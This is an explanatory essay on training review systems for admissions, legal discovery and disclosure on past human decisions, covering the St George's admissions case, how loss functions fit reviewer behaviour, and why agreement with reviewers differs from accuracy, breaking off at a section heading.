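# Training AI on human decisions in high-stakes review: when agreement with reviewers is the wrong target

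## How a review system learns from past human decisions

A review system is a computer program that sorts documents, cases or people for a decision, such as which emails a company must give its opponent in a lawsuit, which lines of a government file to black out, or which applicants to interview. Developers commonly build such a system from human reviewers' past decisions and judge it by how often it matches the reviewers. St George's Hospital Medical School in London did this with its applicants more than forty years ago, and an official inquiry later established what the program had learned from the school's past selection decisions.

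In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and himself an admissions assessor, set out to automate the first sift of application forms. This sift eliminated about three-quarters of applicants, and roughly 70 per cent of those interviewed received an offer, so it largely determined who got one. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how he and his colleagues screened candidates and wrote a program to do the same. He wanted to save labour and hoped the program would remove inconsistencies in how staff handled the forms.

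*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, reports that Franglen kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum gives the same figure as the share of cases on which the program and panel agreed, in a year when both assessed the applicants. These are different statistics, since two sets of scores can rise and fall together but put the cut-off for interview in different places, and it is unclear from the two accounts which one Franglen computed. The school's administrators took the result as proof that the program could replace the human selectors, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

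The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, the penalty was 15 points for a non-European name and about 3 on average for being a woman. *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes a test of the program in 1986. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at St George's, asked the administrator running it to enter one applicant first as male and Caucasian, then as female and non-Caucasian. The score rose from 19, which would have led to an interview, to 37, which would have led to a rejection. Higher scores were evidently worse, and the 18-point difference matches the sum of the two penalties. According to Lowry and Macpherson, as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

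Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body then responsible for investigating breaches of Britain's race relations law. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in its admissions. It published its report on 25 February 1988, and a minister told Parliament four days later that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures, as Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* records.

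The finding applied to the human selectors as well as the software. In their editorial, Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". They based this on the match rate, and Franglen's own account strongly supports it. He had told an internal review that the rules about names and birthplaces came from data on earlier admissions. He offered this as reassurance, and the school went on using the program. The commission described the problem as cultural as well as technical. It criticised the many staff who had no idea what the program contained, and those who knew but failed to report the bias. St George's does not seem to have been unusually prejudiced for its time, since 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. The commission had concrete evidence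 to work from because the program recorded the selectors' habits as numbers.

Each of the panel's gradings was a *label*, the recorded decision attached to an example, from which a system learns. The *target*, the quantity a system is trained to predict, was the grading the panel would give. *Imitation* is training a system to output what the human reviewer would have decided. When Franglen tested the program, he also used the panel's gradings as the *reference standard*, the set of answers that a tester treats as correct. Because the panel's judgement was both the target and the reference standard, the test could not expose a prejudice that the panel held. A program without the two penalties would presumably have matched the panel slightly less well, and so looked worse.

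### Three kinds of disclosure review

Reviewers who sort documents for disclosure decide what another party may see. They review large numbers of documents and leave a record of every decision, so their work is an obvious source of training data for a review system.

Legal discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents from the other. Reviewers go through a party's emails and files and mark each one as *responsive* or not, depending on whether it falls within the other side's request. They then remove the *privileged* documents, mainly confidential exchanges between lawyer and client about legal advice, which the party may withhold even though they are responsive. A big commercial case can involve millions of documents, so lawyers often label a sample and let software classify or rank the rest.

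Freedom-of-information laws, such as the US Act of 1966 and the British Act of 2000, let the public request records that public bodies hold. An official finds the records and checks them for *exempt* material, which the law allows the body to withhold under a stated exception, such as one for personal privacy or open police investigations. The official must usually redact the exempt passages and release the rest, so the decision is often about a sentence or a single name.

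Declassification reviewers judge whether releasing a record that a government once marked secret would still harm national security or foreign relations. They often do this decades after the document was written, and more than one agency may have a say over the same page. The US State Department has given part of this work to a model trained on its reviewers' past decisions.

Wrongly releasing a document and wrongly withholding one harm different people. If a reviewer releases a privileged letter in discovery, the client suffers. A court may order the other side to return it, but the opposing lawyers have already read it. When a public body releases exempt material, it may harm a private person named in the file, a police informant, or a company whose trade secrets are now public. A bad declassification can expose an intelligence source or embarrass an ally. Wrong withholding harms the litigant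 who never gets the evidence, the requester, and journalists, historians and the wider public, who mostly do not know what they are missing. The reviewer usually works for the party or agency that holds the documents and will take the blame for a wrong release. Reviewers therefore probably lean toward withholding, and a system trained on their decisions would probably do the same.

### What fitting to labels does

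Franglen analysed the panel's choices and adjusted his program until it matched them. A modern classifier, a program that assigns each item to a category, is developed in a similar way, except that a numerical procedure sets its rules.

In freedom-of-information review, for example, a passage is labelled 1 if the official withheld it and 0 if the official released it. The developer turns each passage into a list of numbers, x, such as word counts or a numerical summary computed by a language model. The classifier is a formula with adjustable parameters that converts x into a number q between 0 and 1. A *loss function* assigns a penalty based on the gap between q and the label. The training procedure changes the parameters in small steps to lower the average penalty over the training examples. The developer then tests the classifier on labelled passages that were not used in training.

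*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a machine learning textbook, introduces the idea with the task of predicting the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes comes from counting the males and females at each number of rings and choosing the majority. In the book's data, that means predicting "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine. The rule is a tally of labels. This does no harm with snails because the label records the animal's sex, but in disclosure review the label records what an official did with a passage, so the rule is a tally of officials' decisions.

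The point survives when the classifier outputs a probability. Write r(x) for the probability that the reviewer withholds a passage with features x. A standard choice of penalty is the log loss, which is −log q when the label is 1 and −log(1 − q) when it is 0. Since the prediction for one value of x does not constrain the prediction for another, the average loss can be minimised at each x separately, a step that Hardt and Recht also use. At a given x the expected loss is

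−r(x) log q − (1 − r(x)) log(1 − q).

The slope of the expected log loss with respect to q is −r(x)/q + (1 − r(x))/(1 − q), which is zero only at the minimum, q = r(x). Squared error has the same minimum because the expected value of (label − q)² is (q − r(x))² + r(x)(1 − r(x)), and the second term does not depend on q. So under either loss, the best possible prediction is r(x), the probability that the reviewer would say yes. A real classifier only approximates r(x) because its formula is limited and it learns from a finite number of examples.

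Now write c(x) for the probability that a passage with features x really is exempt under the law. Suppose that at this x reviewers wrongly withhold a fraction a of the passages that are not exempt, and wrongly release a fraction b of those that are. Then

r(x) = c(x)(1 − b) + (1 − c(x))a,

and the two probabilities differ by (1 − c(x))a − c(x)b. They coincide if reviewers make no mistakes, or if their mistakes in one direction happen to balance those in the other.

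Suppose 100 passages name a foreign official and look alike to the classifier, but only 20 are exempt. The reviewers correctly withhold those 20 and, out of caution, also withhold 40 of the other 80. The share that is exempt, c(x), is 0.2, and the share the reviewers withhold, r(x), is 0.6. A classifier trained on these decisions will learn 0.6, and more examples from the same reviewers will only bring it closer to that number. If the agency then withholds every passage that scores above 0.5, it will withhold all 100, 80 of them wrongly, which is twice as many errors as the reviewers made.

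Weighting errors by their seriousness does not fix this. Hardt and Recht prove that for a yes-or-no decision, the rule with the lowest expected loss compares the probability of yes with a threshold determined by the losses assigned to each outcome. If a correct answer has zero loss and releasing wrongly is nine times as bad as withholding wrongly, the system should withhold whenever the probability that withholding is correct is at least 0.1. But the proof takes the target as given. If the target is the reviewer's decision, "releasing wrongly" means releasing something the reviewer would have withheld, so the agency is only weighting disagreements with its reviewers. This changes the threshold, but the system still compares it with r(x).

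### Language models with written guidelines

Large language models seem to avoid these problems. An agency can give the model the text of the exemptions and its own review manual, and ask it to apply them to each passage without showing it any past decisions. At that stage, the model's answers come from the guidelines and from whatever it learned about such documents in its general training, so it is not directly imitating the agency's reviewers.

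But the agency will want to know whether the answers are good, and the easiest way to check is to test the model on old cases. Suppose it matches the recorded decisions 80 per cent of the time. Someone reads through the mismatches, notices that reviewers nearly always withheld the names of junior staff, and adds a line saying so to the prompt (the written instructions that the model receives). The match rate rises to 84 per cent, so the line is kept. Another edit lowers the rate and is removed. After fifty rounds, the prompt has been tuned as adjustable parameters would be, with the mismatch rate as the loss. This is fairly close to what Franglen did in the 1970s. Where the manual and the reviewers' habits conflict, each round moves the prompt towards the habits, even if nobody intends it to.

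Tuning the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, does the same thing more thoroughly. In the usual form of fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to give a high probability to the recorded answer. This again minimises the log loss, whose optimum is r(x). Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the weights to earn a reward. If the reward is one point for each match with the past decision, the best strategy is to give whichever answer reviewers gave more often to passages of that kind. The model's answers then follow the past decisions, though the guidelines may still be at the top of the prompt and the model may cite them in its explanations.

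Past decisions can shape a review system to different degrees. A few prompt edits checked against several dozen old cases may only clear up an ambiguity in the manual, and past practice is a reasonable guide to what an ambiguous manual meant. After fine-tuning on a hundred thousand decisions, the manual probably has little influence wherever practice departs from it. In both cases, the agency uses the reviewers' decisions as its reference standard and selects for whatever scores well against it.

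None of the training methods described here determines what the system should predict. The target could be the decision an ordinary reviewer would make under normal working conditions, which is what the archive records. It could also be the decision senior reviewers would make with more time and information, the legally correct decision, or the chance that release would injure someone. An agency that trains on its archive has chosen the first, often without noticing that it had a choice.

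## Agreement with reviewers and correctness are different quantities

St George's accepted Franglen's program because its results matched the selection panel's. Makers of review software still call this kind of match accuracy. Nuix's *Glossary*, part of the online help for a document-review product, defines "accuracy" as the proportion of scored documents that the program and the human reviewer label the same way. A more exact name for that proportion is *agreement*, the share of cases on which two judges, human or machine, give the same answer. *Correctness* means that a decision meets the standard the review exists to apply, whoever made it. A judge's accuracy, in the ordinary sense, is the share of its decisions that are correct.

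If the reviewers never err, a system's agreement with them equals its accuracy. Otherwise, agreement can be higher or lower than accuracy, by an amount that depends on how often the reviewers err and whether the system errs on the same documents.

### Five measures from one table

When the telephone company Verizon was buying its rival MCI, the US Department of Justice demanded documents to judge the effect on competition. Working seven days a week for about four months, 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million items at a cost of $13.6 million, and Verizon handed over about 176,000. Some two years later, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2009), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, drew a random sample of 5,000 documents from that review and had two new teams review them again. Teams A and B each had five experienced reviewers from a firm that specialises in legal review, and neither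 team knew the original lawyers' decisions. Team A's decisions compare with the original ones as follows.

| | Team A: responsive | Team A: non-responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: responsive | 238 | 250 | 488 |
| Original: non-responsive | 971 | 3,541 | 4,512 |
| Total | 1,209 | 3,791 | 5,000 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of documents on which the two judges gave the same answer, which here is (238 + 3,541) / 5,000, or about 76 per cent. Of the 3,779 matches, 3,541 are documents that both judges called non-responsive. Most of the collection had nothing to do with the request, so two judges could agree on most documents and still disagree about nearly all the ones that mattered.

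*Overlap* leaves those documents out. It is the number of documents both judges called responsive divided by the number at least one did: 238 / (238 + 250 + 971), or 16 per cent. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, calculated this figure from the published counts and found an overlap of 28 per cent between Teams A and B, so the teams disagreed on most of the documents that either called responsive.

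*Cohen's kappa* uses all four cells but subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance. The original lawyers marked 9.8 per cent of the sample responsive and Team A marked 24.2 per cent. If each had marked documents at that rate without reading them, both would have said "responsive" on about 2.4 per cent of documents and "non-responsive" on about 68.4 per cent, which makes 70.8 per cent agreement by luck alone. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that was achievable:

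κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.756 − 0.708) / (1 − 0.708) ≈ 0.16.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?* (Webber, 2012) gives the same 0.16 and compares it with values of 0.45 to 0.51 for assessors at a government-sponsored contest for search systems. The 0.16 is low even for lawyers' reviews, since *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (2025) cites a range of 0.31 to 0.59 from earlier work on legal discovery.

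To calculate *recall* and *precision*, one of the two judges has to be treated as the reference standard. Recall is the share of the reference judge's flagged items that the other judge also flagged, and precision is the share of the other judge's flagged items that the reference judge also flagged. With the original review as the reference, Team A's recall is 238 / 488, or 49 per cent, and its precision is 238 / 1,209, or 20 per cent. With Team A as the reference, the original review has a recall of 20 per cent and a precision of 49 per cent. The counts are the same either way, and we cannot tell from them which judge made the mistakes.

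Two companies that sell discovery services also volunteered their software, Systems C and D, which classified all 1.8 million documents that the researchers could extract from the review database. The next table compares all four re-reviews with the original decisions, and adds a hypothetical rule that marks every document non-responsive. The overlap and kappa figures for the systems are calculated from the published counts.

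| Compared with the original review | Agreement | Overlap | Kappa | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 76% | 16% | 0.16 | 49% | 20% |
| Team B | 72% | 16% | 0.15 | 54% | 18% |
| System C | 83% | 21% | 0.25 | 46% | 27% |
| System D | 84% | 23% | 0.29 | 53% | 29% |
| "Non-responsive" every time | 90% | 0% | 0 | 0% | undefined |

The systems agreed with the original lawyers more often than the human teams did. But an imaginary rule that marks every document non-responsive would agree with the lawyers more often than either and find no responsive documents, because the lawyers marked 4,512 of the 5,000 documents non-responsive. Nuix warns its users that high accuracy is possible without finding many of the truly positive documents. Agencies that test declassification models face the same problem when most records receive the same decision.

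Some of the systems' lead has a similar cause. They marked 16 to 17 per cent of documents responsive, against 24 and 29 per cent for the teams. Because the original review judged most documents non-responsive, marking fewer documents responsive raises the agreement expected by chance, which is about 78 per cent for System C and 71 per cent for Team A. The systems still have higher kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so they did follow the original decisions more closely than the teams did. Roitblat and colleagues suggest that this is partly because software applies the same rule every time, whereas people's decisions vary when they are tired or distracted.

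### From matching the review to "reasonable"

American procedural rules require a lawyer to certify that a discovery response follows a reasonable inquiry, but they do not require perfection. Roitblat and colleagues assume that having trained people read every document is a reasonable way to find the responsive ones, though often at an unreasonable cost. They argue that a computer system that performs as well as this standard practice "should be considered reasonable by this standard". They measured performance mainly by agreement with the original review and concluded that both systems they tested met the standard.

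All three authors worked in the business. Roitblat's affiliations included OrcaTec, an electronic discovery company, Kershaw had her own firm of attorneys and consultants, and Oot was a senior litigator at Verizon, which supplied the data. OrcaTec (2010) repeated the argument on its company blog that January. These ties do not make the counts wrong, but they are a reason to check the conclusion against them. The authors published the counts in enough detail for anyone to recompute the results, and the counts contradict one claim. The paper states that the systems were at least as accurate as the human re-review on every measure, but System C's recall was lower than either team's and System D's was lower than Team B's.

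The authors warn against comparing the systems directly with the teams, because one of the systems based its classifications partly on the re-reviewers' decisions. They also doubt that they have solid enough grounds to claim to know which documents were truly relevant. However, neither company saw the original lawyers' decisions, so the systems could not have copied them. The systems' agreement with those decisions is therefore more informative than the match rate of a program trained on the labels it is tested against.

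The inference is a fairly strong argument for parity. A court that accepts the lawyers' review has little reason to reject a cheaper process that does the job equally well. But the argument depends entirely on the lawyers' review being good, and the study contains some evidence on whether it was.

Teams A and B disagreed on 1,487 of the 5,000 documents. Oot settled each of these without knowing what the original reviewers had decided about it. This is *adjudication*, a second, more careful decision by a senior judge on cases where earlier judges differ. (The organisers of a 2009 retrieval contest used a version of it too.) Where the teams agreed, their shared answer stood. The adjudicated answers compare with the original review like this:

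| | Adjudicated: responsive | Adjudicated: non-responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Original: responsive | 216 | 272 |
| Original: non-responsive | 739 | 3,773 |

If the adjudicated answers are right, the original review found 216 of 955 responsive documents, a recall of about 23 per cent. Of the 488 documents it marked responsive, 216 were correct, a precision of about 44 per cent. The review cost $13.6 million and agreed with the adjudicated answers on 79.8 per cent of documents. Marking every document non-responsive would have produced slightly higher agreement, at 80.9 per cent.

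The adjudicated answers can also be wrong. Oot looked only at documents the teams disagreed on, so any mistake both teams made counts as correct. Both teams also marked far more documents responsive than the original lawyers had, and may have read the request too broadly. If so, some of the 739 "missed" documents were never responsive, and the original review was better than 23 per cent suggests.

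Grossman and Cormack show how much scores depend on the choice of reference. Measured against the adjudicated answers, Team A had a recall of 77 per cent and a precision of 61 per cent. Measured against the original review, the same decisions had a recall of 49 per cent and a precision of 20 per cent. The higher scores are probably inflated, since Team A's own decisions helped determine the adjudicated answers. Still, the systems' lead over the human teams is small compared with this difference, and Grossman and Cormack call the comparison between software and people inconclusive.

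### The accuracy that an agreement rate allows

Suppose a system agrees with a set of labels on a share a of cases, and a share q of the labels are correct. For yes-or-no decisions, the system is right only when it agrees with a correct label or disagrees with a wrong one.

Write t for the share of cases in which the system agrees with a correct label. The share in which it disagrees with a wrong label is then 1 − a − q + t, and adding the two gives

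accuracy = 1 − a − q + 2t.

The value of t depends on which labels the system disagrees with, and the agreement rate does not reveal that. But t cannot be larger than a or q, and it cannot be smaller than zero or a + q − 1. Putting in the largest and smallest possible values gives

|a + q − 1| ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − q|.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are wrongly labelled, so that q = 0.90. A system that agrees with 97 per cent of the labels disagrees with 30. At best, all 30 disagreements fall on wrong labels, and the system is right on 900 + 30 = 930 documents. At worst, they all fall on correct labels, and it is right on 900 − 30 = 870. Its accuracy is therefore between 0.87 and 0.93.

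If 100 of 1,000 documents are labelled wrongly, a system that agrees with 90 per cent of the labels could have an accuracy anywhere from 80 to 100 per cent. It is right on every document if the 100 labels it disagrees with are the wrong ones, but on only 800 if those labels are all correct.

Raising agreement from 90 to 97 per cent therefore raises the lowest accuracy the system could have and reduces the highest. The system with 97 per cent agreement must have reproduced at least 70 of the 100 labelling mistakes. Once agreement exceeds the accuracy of the labels, every further gain reduces the highest possible accuracy, because even a system that matches every correct label must also match some wrong ones to reach that level of agreement. At 100 per cent agreement, the system is exactly as accurate as its labels.

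In the earlier example of passages naming foreign officials, the reviewers labelled 60 of 100 passages correctly, and the classifier, which withheld all 100, agreed with 60 of the labels. With a and q both at 0.6, the bounds allow any accuracy from 20 to 100 per cent, and the classifier's accuracy was the minimum, 20 per cent.

Some developers do estimate how accurate their labels are. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for training software to detect when a telephone caller has finished speaking, estimates that about 97.1 per cent of its labels are correct. It points out that a model scoring much above this would be agreeing with the labellers' errors. Its best model scores 86.13 per cent. With about 2.9 per cent of the labels wrong, the model's true accuracy lies between about 83 and 89 per cent, so label quality is not yet the main limit on its performance. The estimate of label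 accuracy is rough, because it rests on 197 clips judged by one listener, and three of those judgements turned out to be wrong.

### Independent errors and shared ones

The bounds are wide because they hold wherever the mistakes fall. The simplest assumption is that the two judges err independently, so that one judge's mistake on a document makes the other's neither more nor less likely. If each is 90 per cent accurate, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so they will agree on 82 per cent. Someone who treated one of them as the reference standard would report that the other was 82 per cent accurate, which is eight points too low.

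*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a general formula for this distortion and a way to reverse it. Let θ be the true accuracy of a system's answers, s the chance that a human checker approves a right answer, and α the chance that the checker approves a wrong one. The share of answers that the checker marks correct is

r = sθ + α(1 − θ), so that θ = (r − α) / (s − α).

With s = 0.9, α = 0.1 and θ = 0.9, the observed score r is 0.82, and the second formula turns it back into 0.9. A tester who knows how often the checkers err can therefore recover the true accuracy, unless the checkers approve right and wrong answers equally often.

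But α depends on which mistakes the system makes. A system trained on past decisions tends to err where the reviewers erred, and reviewers readily approve mistakes they would have made themselves. In the example with 97 per cent agreement, the reviewers' labels match at least 77 per cent of the system's wrong answers, compared with 10 per cent if the errors were independent. A tester who assumed independence would get θ = (0.97 − 0.1) / 0.8, an accuracy of 109 per cent, and would know that something was wrong. At 88 per cent agreement, the formula would give a believable accuracy of 97.5 per cent, though the true figure could be as low as 78 per cent.

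When errors are independent, even a perfect system agrees with the labels only as often as the labels are correct (q). Agreement above q is therefore a sign that the system shares the labellers' mistakes, unless it is due to luck in a small sample.

People share mistakes as well, especially when they work together. Webber had two high-school students judge documents from a mock lawsuit, first separately and then jointly, and compared their answers with official ones settled by a senior lawyer. On the batch with general instructions, agreement between the students, measured by kappa, rose from 0.52 to 0.99 when they worked together. The weaker student's kappa with the official answers rose from 0.45 to 0.68, but the stronger student's went from 0.71 to 0.69, so neither did better than the stronger student had alone. With only two students and one topic, the exact figures mean little, but they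 show how far agreement can rise without a matching rise in correctness.

*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes an Irish lawsuit in which barristers worked in pairs with the same briefing, and each also judged some of their partner's documents. Agreement within pairs ranged from 56 to 97 per cent, depending on the category of document. For five of the reviews, solicitors who knew the case well checked the shared documents. In one category, the paired barristers agreed with each other on 86 per cent of documents, but with the solicitors on only 84 and 81 per cent. In another, they agreed with each other on 66 per cent, and each agreed with the solicitors on 74 per cent. A tester who knew only how often a pair agreed could not have predicted how well either barrister would match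 the solicitors.

### "Human-level accuracy"

Developers who claim that a system has reached human-level accuracy are comparing its score with a human score, which can be calculated in several ways. According to *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of language tests, some test-makers average the scores of several human judges, some take a majority vote, and some use the rate at which annotators agree with one another. If the human score is that agreement rate, and the system's score is its agreement with the annotators' labels, neither score measures accuracy.

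In the earlier example, two reviewers are each 90 per cent accurate and agree on 82 per cent of cases. A system that agrees with the first reviewer's labels 90 per cent of the time exceeds the second reviewer's agreement by eight points, and its developer could claim that it outperforms humans. But by the bounds, its accuracy could be anywhere from 80 per cent, ten points below either reviewer, to 100 per cent. A system trained on the first reviewer's labels can score higher on agreement by learning that reviewer's mistakes, which the second reviewer had no chance to do.

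In the Verizon data, both the software and a rule that calls every document non-responsive score above human level on agreement with the original review. On recall, System C scores below both human teams. Human level also depends on which humans are measured. Against the adjudicated answers, recall was 23 per cent for the original lawyers, 77 per cent for Team A and 84 per cent for Team B. A vendor using the original lawyers as the benchmark could therefore truthfully claim human-level recall for software that missed three-quarters of the responsive documents.

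Even without a reference standard, the counts put an upper limit on the human teams' average accuracy. On each of the 1,487 documents where Teams A and B disagreed, exactly one team was right. Even if both were right on all the other 3,513, their average accuracy was only (3,513 + 743.5) / 5,000, or about 85 per cent. Any shared mistakes would lower it.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, extend this kind of reasoning into a test for claims that a system outperforms people. They first find an upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy. Two annotators agree at least as often as they are both right. If one being right does not make the other less likely to be right, then both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. The annotators' average accuracy is therefore at most the square root of the average agreement over all pairs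 (counting each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves).

Xu and colleagues then find a floor for the system's accuracy. They assume that where the combined human label is wrong, the system is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Its accuracy is then at least as high as its agreement with the labels, so that agreement is the floor. If the floor is above the ceiling on the average annotator's accuracy, the system is more accurate than the average annotator, with a confidence that depends on the sample size. Using this test, they concluded that some models for judging sentiment and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another were very probably superhuman.

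The second assumption is the doubtful one for a system trained on reviewers' decisions. In a yes-or-no task, it requires the system to get more than half of the wrongly labelled cases right. If 100 labels in 1,000 are wrong, the system must disagree with more than 50 of them, so its agreement rate must be below 95 per cent. A system with 97 per cent agreement therefore violates the assumption. Below 95 per cent, the agreement rate doesn't show whether the assumption holds.

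The method is most likely to fail on *systematic errors*, mistakes reviewers make in the same direction on the same kind of case, because a classifier learns these as readily as any other pattern. On the passages naming foreign officials, the classifier repeated all 40 of the reviewers' mistakes. The method would have put the classifier's accuracy at 60 per cent or more, three times the true figure.

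*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) rejects such claims about language models more generally. The paper found faults, many of which favoured the systems, in the test data, the scoring and the way researchers had obtained the human scores. It concluded that there was no real evidence that the models of the time were superhuman, and that nobody could claim the opposite either without better-designed comparisons. Models have improved enormously since then, but the objection is to how they were measured, so it also applies to a more capable model scored in the same way.

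A fair comparison would score people and software against answers that neither had supplied. The Verizon study came close. It had adjudicated answers for 5,000 documents, and two systems had classified the same collection. But one system had already used those answers, and the human teams had helped produce them.

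## Whether disagreement means error or a hard case

Every calculation so far that counted a label as wrong assumed that the document had a right answer. When two reviewers disagree, one of them may have made a mistake by reading too fast or misunderstanding the instructions. But the standard may also be indeterminate, meaning it does not settle what to do with the document. A case on which informed, careful people could reasonably reach either answer is an *arguable case*, and neither reviewer is wrong about it. If most disagreements were about arguable cases, there would be few correct answers to test a system against, and matching the reviewers might be the most anyone could ask of it.

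We cannot tell from agreement rates alone whether a disagreement reflects an error or a hard case. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, illustrate this with a game. They showed 25 letter Ts to eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, and asked them to pick out those that were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. The height and width of every T differed by more than 5 per cent, so each had a right answer. The players still produced nine different sets of answers. One player picked 22 Ts and two picked none. Accuracy ranged from 48 to 96 per cent. The agreement rates resembled those in studies of document review, including the Verizon one, and someone who saw only those rates might have concluded that the answers were a matter of opinion.

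### The TREC 2009 appeals

The Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, is a series of contests for search systems under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2009 its legal track set seven mock requests for documents, and each team submitted the documents it considered responsive. To score the teams, the organisers had law students and contract lawyers label a sample of documents for each request. Teams could appeal any of these labels to the senior lawyer who had written the guidelines for that request and whose ruling was final.

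The first-pass reviewers assessed 49,285 documents. The teams appealed 2,976 of the labels, or about 6 per cent, though Grossman and Cormack give the figure as 5 per cent. The teams won 2,652 of the appeals, or 89 per cent.

Grossman and Cormack re-examined a sample of the overturned labels and judged the senior lawyer clearly right on nearly 90 per cent of the documents and clearly wrong on about 5 per cent. Only about 5 per cent were arguable. The two researchers had predicted that most would be arguable, and many other participants also suspected that the overturned labels were on borderline documents. The sample had more than 600 documents, with 50 chosen at random from each group of overturned labels, or the whole group if it was smaller. One of the researchers re-read each document against the request and the guidelines, and marked it as clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive or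 arguable.

*Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), an earlier version of the study, reproduces some of the emails. One request asked for anything about destroying or shredding documents, and a contract lawyer marked an email containing the words "I'll be shredding 'till 11am" as non-responsive. Another request covered fantasy football, and a contract lawyer rejected a message that read "You owe $80 for fantasy football. When can you pay?" Reviewers also accepted emails they should have rejected, such as one about baseball for the football request.

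The arguable emails are harder to classify. In one, the sender asked where to store some original guarantees. The shredding request also covered the retention of documents, and it is unclear whether choosing where to file something counts as retention. In another, the sender teased a colleague about watching "that manly Monday night Football". The guidelines excluded jokes about football unless they referred to a specific player, team or game, and it is debatable whether this joke did.

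In the 2011 version, Grossman and Cormack infer from the small number of appeals that the first-pass labels were about 95 per cent accurate. That figure leaves out much of what their own breakdown of 47,299 of the documents shows.

| First-pass label | Documents | Overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 5,386 | 1,552 | 28.8% |
| Non-responsive | 41,913 | 1,100 | 2.6% |

The many non-responsive documents raise the overall figure, as they did for percent agreement in the Verizon review. If a system had been trained on these labels, more than a quarter of its examples of "responsive" documents would have been wrong.

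The mistakes were also concentrated in two requests, one about a type of commodity deal called a prepay transaction and the other about energy schedules and bids, which account for 80 per cent of the overturned "responsive" labels. The senior lawyers overturned more than half of the "responsive" labels on each, compared with 2.5 per cent on the football request. This pattern more likely comes from reviewers repeatedly misunderstanding what the two technical requests covered than from tiredness. Grossman and Cormack's "human error" therefore seems to include systematic error as well as momentary slips, and adding more reviewers with the same misunderstanding would not have corrected the systematic error.

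The study probably missed some arguable cases. Grossman and Cormack presumed that labels nobody appealed were right, but the teams may have shared some of the reviewers' mistakes. They estimated that only about 0.45 per cent of all the assessed documents were arguable, but this counts only documents from successful appeals. They point out that every stage of selection favoured controversial documents, which should have raised the share of arguable ones. The appeals may have had the opposite effect, since a team has most to gain by contesting labels that are plainly wrong. If the senior lawyer upheld the first-pass label on an arguable document, that document never entered the sample.

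Both researchers had taken part in the contest, Cormack as a competitor and Grossman as the senior lawyer for the shredding request. Cormack re-read 100 documents from that request and judged nine arguable and one wrongly decided. Grossman then ruled on those ten again without seeing the earlier decisions, and this time she could answer "arguable". She repeated five of her rulings, reversed three and called two documents arguable.

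These were the most doubtful documents out of 100, so she was presumably more consistent on the rest. But the two researchers also disagreed about which documents were arguable. Of the nine that Cormack had found arguable, Grossman now called eight clear, and on three of those eight she had previously made the opposite judgment. One reader's confidence is weak evidence that a document is clear, so the 5 per cent figure is rough. But even if the true share of arguable documents were three times as high, error would still explain most of the overturned labels.

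### Seven teams and one set of documents

Barnett and Godjevac, in *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a different set of reviews. A company choosing between five document review providers had them all review the same 28,209 documents and compared their answers with those of its outside lawyers. When this produced no clear winner, the company compared the providers' answers with those of a second law firm. It eventually decided that neither firm's answers were accurate enough to serve as a reference standard.

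Each team gave one answer for each email and its attachments. Barnett and Godjevac compared 12,130 of these groups after removing faulty entries. All seven teams agreed on only 43 per cent of them, calling 9 per cent responsive and 34 per cent non-responsive. The strictest team marked 23 per cent responsive and the most inclusive marked 54 per cent. Pairs of teams agreed on an average of 75 per cent, with kappas from 0.34 to 0.70.

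Barnett and Godjevac, who worked for the software company Autonomy, argue that relevance is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no question forces each team to choose a cutoff, and each chooses a different one.

The 43 per cent is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because seven teams that were each 89 per cent accurate and erred independently would all agree about 43 per cent of the time even if every document had a clear answer. The splits between teams are more informative. Independent errors at that rate would produce a four-to-three split on about 3.5 per cent of the groups, but the real teams split four to three on 19 per cent. Their disagreements were concentrated on particular documents, as one would expect if those documents were borderline.

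That doesn't make those documents arguable, because the players in the T game also seem to have drawn the line in very different places, and each T still had a right answer. If the company's review protocol defined where the line was, the teams that drew it elsewhere made systematic errors; otherwise, many of the documents that divided the teams were arguable. To find out, someone would have had to re-read the disputed documents against the protocol, as Grossman and Cormack did with theirs.

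### Variation as information

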